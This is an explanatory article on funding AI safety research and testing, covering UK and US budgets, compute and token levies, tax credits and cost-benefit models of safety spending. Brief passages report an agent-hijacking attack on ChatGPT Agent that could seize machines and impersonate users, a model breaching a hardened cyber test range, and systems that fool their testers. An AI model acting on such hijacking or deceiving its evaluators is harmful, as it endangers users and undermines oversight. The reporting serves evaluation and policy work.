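# Public Funding for AI Safety Research and Compute Levies

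## What public money for AI safety buys and how it can be raised

Public funding for AI safety is the money governments spend on researching how to make artificial intelligence (AI) reliable and controllable, testing the most capable AI models, and enforcing rules for the companies that build them. Most of it comes from general taxation, and the sums are small. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some researchers and lawmakers want AI companies to pay instead. The companies could pay ordinary regulatory fees or a compute levy, which is a charge based on how much computing power a company uses or buys.

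Levies for safety are a small part of a much larger debate about taxing AI. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) describes taxes on chips, data center electricity, AI revenue, layoffs and much else. Many supporters of such taxes want to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, as Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish three purposes: discouraging harmful activity by taxing it, moving money to people whom AI leaves worse off, and paying for oversight. A tax for oversight can be low because it only has to cover the cost of the oversight.

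### What the money buys

Governments mostly fund AI safety research through grants. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the first 60 awards of its Alignment Project. Alignment is the problem of building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available works out to an average of about £450,000 per award.

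One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays to test the method at meaningful scale and to find out whether the added predictability helps steer a model toward safer behavior.

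The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February AISI expected to take applications for another round of the program that summer. It has since closed applications and thinks a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to make other academic grants, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

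Government specialists test AI models, often before release, to see what they could do if misused or left unsupervised. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The result has limits because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. The median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, far less than five months of skilled labor. This example suggests that a testing budget goes mainly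 to staff, and that the spending has to continue because a test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are more capable.

CAISI, whose full name since 2026 is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, does similar work in the United States. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out computer tasks for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, taken over the machines the agent was using, and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

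Neither of these projects compelled a company to do anything. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. Enforcement needs different staff, with legal powers to check what companies file, investigate suspected violations and seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, for example, creates an office for this inside the state's financial regulator. Faivre and Cen argue that many AI laws assume governments have this capacity but don't fund it, and that governments struggle to compete with private employers for qualified staff.

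### Routes for raising it

General taxation is the default source of public money. In the United States, Congress must first pass an authorization, a law that permits a program and may suggest a sum, and then an appropriation, which provides the money and which Congress normally passes each year. A bill that authorizes $50 million for AI testing therefore provides nothing until Congress appropriates the money, and Congress may appropriate less or none. Faivre and Cen see the dependence on yearly appropriations as a weakness, because political priorities shift while the need for oversight continues. They also point out that Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

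A regulatory assessment is a compulsory fee that divides a regulator's costs among the companies it oversees. If an office costs $12 million a year and oversees six companies, each might owe $2 million, or the law might base each share on company size. The total depends on the regulator's budget, not the industry's profits. Tobacco companies pay fees toward their own regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, and Faivre and Cen offer this as a precedent for AI. An agency can spend its fees without yearly approval from Congress only if a statute gives it standing permission. Otherwise the fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides each year what the agency can spend.

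Earmarking reserves the revenue of a tax or fee for a stated purpose. US fuel taxes go to the Highway Trust Fund, and California spends part of the revenue from a 2016 tobacco tax increase on prevention lessons in schools. Without an earmark, legislators could spend the revenue from a tax on AI companies on anything. An earmark can also direct the money away from safety. Representative Greg Casar's 2026 bill to tax AI use would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The drawback of earmarking is rigidity. Revenue rises and falls with whatever is taxed, and there is no particular reason for a testing office's needs to change at the same pace.

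Fines are a poor source of regular income, although they have the appeal of making the guilty pay. The money arrives only after an agency has proved that a company broke a rule, so the agency needs other funding first. If every company complied, there would be no revenue. An agency funded by fines would also have a conflict of interest, because its budget would depend on finding violations.

With a tax credit for private research, the government gives up revenue and the company picks the projects. It is hard to define what counts as safety research, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and a company could relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Faivre and Cen warn in general terms that credits complicate enforcement and invite gaming. A more immediate problem in the United States is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not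 profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali notes. An ordinary credit against that tax would therefore be worth little to them for now.

Companies can also give in kind. The Alignment Project can offer its researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, on top of cash. For testers, the most valuable contribution is access to a model before release, and developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. But companies can stop providing this support. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from the UK until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October AISI was testing the latest generation, including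 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A larger budget would not have helped AISI in September, because access to an unreleased model is not for sale and a government without the power to demand it depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Compute, FLOP and tokens

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It can be counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 20,000 such chips running at top speed. Real chips run slower than their top speed, so it would take longer. Laws refer to the total number of operations in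 a training run rather than the number a chip performs per second.

Compute appeals to tax designers for much the same reasons it appeals to regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. A chip is a physical object that one party uses at a time, and inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. When the paper was written, TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors. Few firms can afford the tens of thousands of chips that must run at once to train an advanced model. A tax authority would therefore deal with few sellers and few large buyers.

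Most data centers also host work unrelated to AI, so a chip count or a satellite picture of a building is not enough to determine what a company owes under a compute levy. A levy on training alone would also miss most AI computing. Sastry and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that 80% to 90% of it went into running models rather than training them. Gordon and Patel observe that the base for a tax on training compute also shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

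Another way to measure use is to count tokens, the units of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes and produces. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and a token tax would add a surcharge to each sale. AISI's median test run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favor a token tax partly because it collects money where people use AI, regardless of where the computers are. But a large model's token usually costs more to produce than a small model's, and a company could redefine what counts as a token. Casar's bill would guard against redefinition by taxing whichever is higher, tokens or revenue, as the congressman explained in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

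### Compute as a threshold and compute as a base

A law can use compute as a threshold, to decide who pays, or as the tax base, to decide how much they pay. These two uses often get the same name. Suppose an oversight office costs $12 million a year and the industry has three companies. Under a threshold rule, every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP pays an equal share of the cost. Under a base rule, every company pays $2 million for each 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

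| Company | Training compute | Threshold rule | Base rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $6 million | $8 million |
| B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $6 million | $3 million |
| C | 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | nothing | $1 million |

Both rules raise $12 million, but they give companies different incentives. If company A doubles its training compute, its bill stays at $6 million under the threshold rule but rises to $16 million under the base rule. If company C triples its training compute, it crosses the threshold, and its bill under the threshold rule jumps from nothing to $4 million, a third of the total. Under the base rule, C's bill rises from $1 million to $3 million. The base rule therefore gives every company some reason to use less compute, while the threshold rule gives a company near the threshold a reason to stop just short of it. Only the base rule is a compute levy. A law that mentions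 10²⁶ FLOP may contain no such levy, and New York's RAISE Act uses training compute to define which developers it covers.

A law could also combine the two. It could exempt everyone below a threshold and charge the rest by compute, or use compute to decide who pays and revenue to set each payer's share. Faivre and Cen suggest frontier training compute as a possible base for an oversight tax, because frontier training creates the need for oversight. They note that a broader base, such as all cloud computing, would be easier to administer but would also tax unrelated business.

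Accurate measurement matters more when training compute is the base of a levy than when it is only a threshold. A rough estimate will do for a threshold unless the company is close to the line, but a 20% error in the base changes the bill by 20%. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for counting a model's training compute were not yet fully standardized. They treat hardware capacity as a separate quantity, which is easier to check because chips have serial numbers, invoices and published specifications. That favors a levy on chips bought or chip-hours rented over one on the FLOP used to train a particular model, although a hardware levy would also tax computing that may have little to do with frontier AI.

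### Who should pay, and when

Whether the public should pay for AI safety research depends on what companies would do on their own. If their own interests already led them to do enough research and test their models honestly, public money would merely replace private money. If not, there is a case for public funding, and the next question is whether the industry should supply the money. Someone can support public funding for safety research and still think the firms creating the risk should bear the cost, through either a fee that covers the overseers' expenses or a Pigouvian tax, which is meant to match the harm.

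Economic theory does not settle when legislators will fund AI safety. Voters may tell pollsters that they would pay for it while their legislators provide no money until something visibly goes wrong. The evidence on this comes from budgets before and after emergencies, in AI and in older fields. If money comes only after an emergency, the choice between a fee and a levy may matter less than whether somebody has already drafted a workable version of either when legislators want one.

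## Economic theory on who should pay and how much

AI companies have some reason to invest in safety even without government help. A bank loses money when its AI model makes mistakes with customers' accounts, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that invests in safety because it can then charge its business customers higher fees. In this setting, competition among those customers generally leads to more investment.

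Economists have two reasons to expect companies to do too little about AI safety. Safety research is a public good, which means that much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, and a developer does not bear the full cost of the risk it creates. The usual remedies are public spending for the shortage of research and a tax or legal liability for the excess risk.

### Public goods and external costs

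Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behavior in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of five developers. The method is worth $50 million in total, but no developer would pay $30 million for a $10 million benefit. The five could share the cost, though each would do better if the other four paid. A government can solve the problem by paying for the research and publishing the result.

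Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that markets underinvest in invention because other people can copy an idea once somebody has paid to discover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety research, which has high upfront costs and produces results that competitors can use. This is the standard case for public research grants. The paper argues that companies are probably doing too little exploratory safety research, but concedes that it is unclear how much of the work still needed is exploratory.

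A company can keep a discovery secret to protect its advantage, but then nobody else's models become safer. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) gives the contrasting example of Volvo, which let competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959 and became one of the world's best-known car brands partly because of its focus on safety. But Ford had promoted seat belts three years earlier without gaining any advantage, so a good reputation is not a dependable reward.

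Who bears the risk is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that people use to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim bears the harm, and the developer may lose nothing.

Suppose a developer could spend another month testing a model before release. The delay would cost $20 million in sales but avoid $5 million of expected harm to the developer and $40 million to other people. Society would gain $45 million for $20 million, but the developer would gain only $5 million, so it releases the model without the tests. Public research would not change this decision, because even a free, published test takes a month to run. A Pigouvian tax of $40 million on releasing the model untested would change it.

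Legal liability can have the same effect by making developers compensate the people they harm, but it works poorly for the largest risks. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, which no company could pay. A tax avoids this difficulty because the company pays before any disaster, but somebody has to estimate the harm in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Guerreiro and others showing that taxes are not enough when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

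Competition between developers makes both problems worse. A company that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's 2026 model of such a race. The finding that competition can increase safety investment is consistent with this, because it concerned competition among the businesses that buy AI.

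### Why the tax need not fund the research

A Pigouvian tax works by changing prices, so the $40 million charge would lead the developer to run the tests whether the government spent the revenue on safety research, schools or tax cuts. Safety research also reduces risk by the same amount whether the money comes from AI companies or from income tax.

The tax revenue also need not match the cost of the research. If 30 developers paid the $40 million charge, the tax would raise $1.2 billion, while the research worth doing might cost $300 million or $5 billion. If the tax led every developer to run the tests, it would raise nothing. A legislature that set the tax rate to cover a research budget would give developers the right incentive only by luck.

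The arguments for spending a compute levy's revenue on safety research are mostly about fairness and politics. Many people think that whoever creates a risk should pay to manage it, and a levy with a stated purpose may be easier to pass. There is also an efficiency argument for the levy itself, that income taxes discourage work while a good Pigouvian tax discourages harm, but it applies equally if the revenue is spent on roads. Compulsory insurance would be another way to link charges on AI companies to safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that if these companies had to join a mutual insurer, which its members own, they would in effect be joining a shared safety research venture.

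A compute levy is only a rough version of a Pigouvian tax, since a careful developer and a careless one pay the same for the same computing. It could even reduce safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models identical developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Cheaper compute makes them safer only if an equal increase in spending on both raises safety faster than performance. In that case, a levy would make them less safe by making compute more expensive.

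The Stanford economist Charles Jones ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by asking, but not answering, whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The rest of the paper is about how much to spend.

### Jones's estimate

The starting point is the value governments place on preventing a death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more, mostly inferred from the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs.

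At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. Jones doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions the comparison because Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and its countermeasures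 had well-defined costs, whereas the deaths AI might cause and the costs of preventing them are more speculative. Lashkari suggests climate change, on which the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP, as another benchmark.

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, extinction happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

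u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice is the point where one more dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the risk it removes is worth. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average US consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones therefore suggests spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

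The full model assumes a risk of 1% over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones varies these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal spending in Jones's paper (% of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
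| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

When spending is very effective, the optimal amount is lower because less money can remove most of the removable risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average optimal share was 8.1% of GDP. The share was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

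These shares are hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, so it counts the cost of one year's spending instead of ten.

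Correcting for this lowers the rough estimate from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, still about $50 billion for the United States. In the full model, the baseline estimate falls to zero because spending the first 1% of a year's GDP costs $850 per person and removes risk worth about $350.

That zero depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much risk the first dollars remove. In the baseline, about $290 billion of US spending removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If the same money removed 5%, the benefit would be about $2,500 per person, roughly three times the cost. The high value of life therefore implies that people should be willing to pay a lot for a large reduction in risk, but working out how much to spend also requires an estimate of what safety research achieves.

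The size of the risk is uncertain too. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, well above Jones's 1%. Lashkari warns that framing and overconfidence can bias such surveys, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a one-off extinction risk above 0.28% would be too high to accept. They note that the world spends close to zero percent of GDP on AI safety and call the underinvestment "colossal". Their claim of underinvestment also holds only if more spending would reduce the risk.

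### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Some philosophers want governments to prevent extinction mainly because it would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democracy can't base its policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They use the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to safety regulations. In symbols, their calculation is

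benefit = (Δp × d × N × VSL) / (1 + r)^t

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, d is each person's chance of dying if it happens, N is the population, VSL is the value of a statistical life, and r is the annual rate at which the government discounts benefits that arrive t years later.

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the average person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. If the package lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's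 range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the package's cost of less than $400 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting future generations. Most of the inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

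Shulman and Thornley's package devotes only a small share to AI, up to $10 billion over the decade for safety and governance. Most of the money goes to biological defense, so the overall result is weak evidence about the AI spending alone. Under the same formula, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000.

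The weakness is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 possible versions of the world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their package buys about 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline. They expect the first dollars to reduce risk the most because so much cheap work remains. They estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI.

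### The call for a third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), later published in *Science*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. A company with a $30 billion AI R&D budget would spend at least $10 billion on these areas.

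The paper briefly justifies the one-third figure as comparable to spending on making AI more capable. It also estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and argues that more computing power alone won't solve problems such as overseeing systems that can fool their testers. These are reasons to spend much more than 1% to 3%, but they would support a fifth or a half about as well as a third. The definition of safety research is broad, covering bias, defenses against influence campaigns and tests for dangerous abilities, so a company could reach a third without doing much work on losing control of AI.

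A fixed share has the practical advantage that safety spending grows with the industry. But companies may not keep to it voluntarily. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI, but according to Arbel, the team received only 1% to 2%.

### Would more money reduce the risk?

A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk each dollar would remove, and pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that attempts to limit the damage from advanced AI may face the same human and technical constraints as attempts to prevent it. It accepts ordinary precautions but objects to those that encourage companies to develop more powerful systems sooner.

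There is some evidence that useful work lacks money. AISI received many more applications for alignment grants than it funded, which counts against the idea that researchers had no use for more funding. This doesn't show how much more funding would reduce risk, because some of the rejected projects may have been poor and good research does not always prevent accidents.

Safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous AI, since more reliable models are more useful. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even when developers have done little to improve safety. Lashkari similarly points out that safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development in Jones's model, although most proposals for reducing the risk would affect that pace.

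Gan models the choice inside one company, which starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety leaves the pace of progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows progress. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety early on lowers that chance to 51%. This takes away about two months' worth of customer services over an 18-month period. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

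These results depend on assumed relationships between compute, knowledge and danger, and Gan presents them as conditional on the scenario. The comparison of where to take the compute from is more useful. If customers can immediately use the compute that becomes free when capability research ends, they lose a lot from delay, and taking compute from them generally harms them less than taking it from capability research. If they can't, taking it from capability research harms them less. Gan calculates that capability research is the better source for one leading developer in either case, because at least 73% of the compute spending in its 2026 accounts was for purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan also finds that reserving a fixed share of compute for safety, chosen in advance, works well unless safety work advances capabilities.

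Choosing projects carefully is the best way to address the worry that safety research will also advance AI capabilities. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for research that makes models more useful, so public money can go to independent testing, methods for detecting deception and other work with less commercial value. This lowers the risk of speeding up AI but does not remove it, because developers can also use a good test to find what to improve.

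### Displacement and free riding

A company might respond to a $10 million public research program by cutting $10 million from its own research budget. The public money would then raise the company's profits without increasing the total amount spent on research. This is most likely when companies would have done the work anyway, such as testing a product for faults that annoy customers, and less likely for a university project that no company planned to fund.

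Displacement also has a limit, because companies can't cut more than they now spend on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. If the industry spent $500 million on safety and governments added $2 billion, the total would still rise by $1.5 billion if every company stopped its own safety spending. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to small public programs than to large ones.

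Countries have a similar problem, because research that prevents a worldwide catastrophe also protects people in countries that paid nothing. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly but doubts that figures from road safety and Covid-19 predict what governments will pay. People who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government could give its own citizens vaccines first, but one country can't keep the benefit of preventing extinction to itself.

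Chevalier uses asteroid defense as a comparison. US spending on planetary defense included a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. On a generous estimate, the spending totaled $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike devastating the United States over ten years by 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $750,000 each. Governments that valued each of these lives at $10 million would have spent much more. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

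Free riding is one explanation, though Chevalier also suggests that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, or that people value preventing extinction less than the sum of the individual lives saved. If the United States slowed its AI development to reduce the risk, other countries could do worse than free ride by speeding up theirs.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the United States doesn't need to capture the whole benefit. Their $646 billion estimate of the benefit includes only American lives and still exceeds the cost. Free riding matters for more expensive projects. If a program cost $1 trillion and achieved the same 0.1-point reduction in risk, the United States would lose money by paying for it alone, but the program would be worthwhile if other countries contributed at least $354 billion. Their argument works for research and testing, where one country's efforts don't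 give others much reason to take more risk. It is less convincing for policies that slow AI development in one country.

### Tax credits instead of direct spending

Arbel argues for a safety research tax credit modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for research on rare diseases. Pharmaceutical companies had money but little reason to spend it on drugs with few buyers, and hundreds of such drugs won approval in the decades after the act. Arbel thinks AI companies similarly have money but little reason to spend it on safety research. A credit could change how even a wealthy company assigns its next team of engineers.

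The political case for a credit is that it imposes no new duties on companies and doesn't slow them down. Arbel presented the credit in April 2026 as a policy for a time when Congress had little interest in regulation. Research supported by a credit also uses the companies' own staff, models and computers, resources that university researchers often lack.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed a 25% tax credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The advocacy group pressed Republicans to include it in their 2025 budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

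Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the proposal with a company that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of the research spending, $10 million, as income on which the company would owe no tax, which would save it $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate. An ordinary credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. For companies with no profits to tax, Haykel suggests a credit that the government pays in cash or that the company can sell.

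The rule about the previous year's spending matters just as much. Suppose the company had spent $35 million the year before. If a 25% credit applies to all $40 million, the government gives up $10 million for $5 million of additional research. If the credit applies only to the increase, it costs the government $1.25 million. Limiting the credit to the increase does more to prevent companies from collecting money for work they already do, but it gives them a weaker reason to maintain a large program.

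The main weakness of a credit is still that safety research is hard to define. A drug company can show that regulators approved its drug for a rare disease, but AI safety has no equivalent, as Narotzki notes in a review of an earlier paper by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, and tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge companies' claims. The advocacy group's proposal makes this harder by covering eight areas, including data privacy and research on how people and AI work together.

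Arbel replies that companies already invest as much as they want in capabilities, so they would have little reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. Audits and the risk of bad publicity would also discourage abuse. This is a reasonable response to the fear that credits would pay for more powerful AI, but it is less convincing about companies relabeling work they had planned anyway, because that requires no elaborate scheme.

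A credit would also have taxpayers reward the companies that create the risk, whereas a Pigouvian tax would charge those companies for it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel try to combine the two by taking back credits from developers whose systems prove unsafe and using the money for public safety work. In the version Narotzki reviewed, companies that failed to meet safety standards would also pay rising penalties, and the revenue would fund independent research.

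## Spending records of governments

By mid-2026 the British and US governments were budgeting tens of millions a year for AI safety research and testing. This is far less than the $50 billion a year that Jones's rough estimate implies for the United States, even after correction.

The table lists the main British and US commitments. Some rows overlap and others cover several years, so adding them up would give a misleading total.

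| Program | Amount | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Announced April 2023 | AI infrastructure and public services, later safety research |
| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Testing and research |
| AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The same work, "to maintain current operations" |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | First round, awarded from 2026 | Research grants, partly with private money |
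| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Whole program, several years | Tools for proving that software is correct |
| Scaling Trust (UK) | Nearly £50 million | Opened in 2026 | Secure dealings between AI agents |
| AI work at the US standards agency NIST | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement, including CAISI |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Part of the $55 million |
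| Technology Modernization Fund loan to CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 together | Testing tools and guidance |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million | Awards announced in 2023 | University research, partly with private money |
| AI Forward (US) | $310 million requested | Fiscal 2025 | Reliable AI, mainly for defense |

### Britain

In April 2023, three years before the AI incidents of 2026, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, without being prompted by any serious AI incident. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

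Safety was only part of the purpose of the UK's £100 million AI taskforce. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for AI models and into using them in public services. The announcement also cited research suggesting that widespread use of these models could triple national productivity growth. The government gave safety more prominence when it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, which would now use the same £100 million to lead "vital AI safety research", according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain therefore funded AI safety research without waiting for an emergency, but it initially justified much of the spending by the expected economic benefits.

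In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, "to maintain current operations". This is a 9% cut followed by three years without an increase. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

Good tests may also become more expensive. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can underestimate what AI models could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails at a task with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. If so, AISI could run the same number of tests on a flat budget but learn less about what the newest models can do.

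The £60 million is not guaranteed. DSIT describes its figures as a guide, and it can move money between years or take it from programs that are not delivering. The government also began merging departments in 2026. Computer Weekly reported that in July Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that setting up the new department would take 12 months and asked for assurances that AISI could keep up its momentum.

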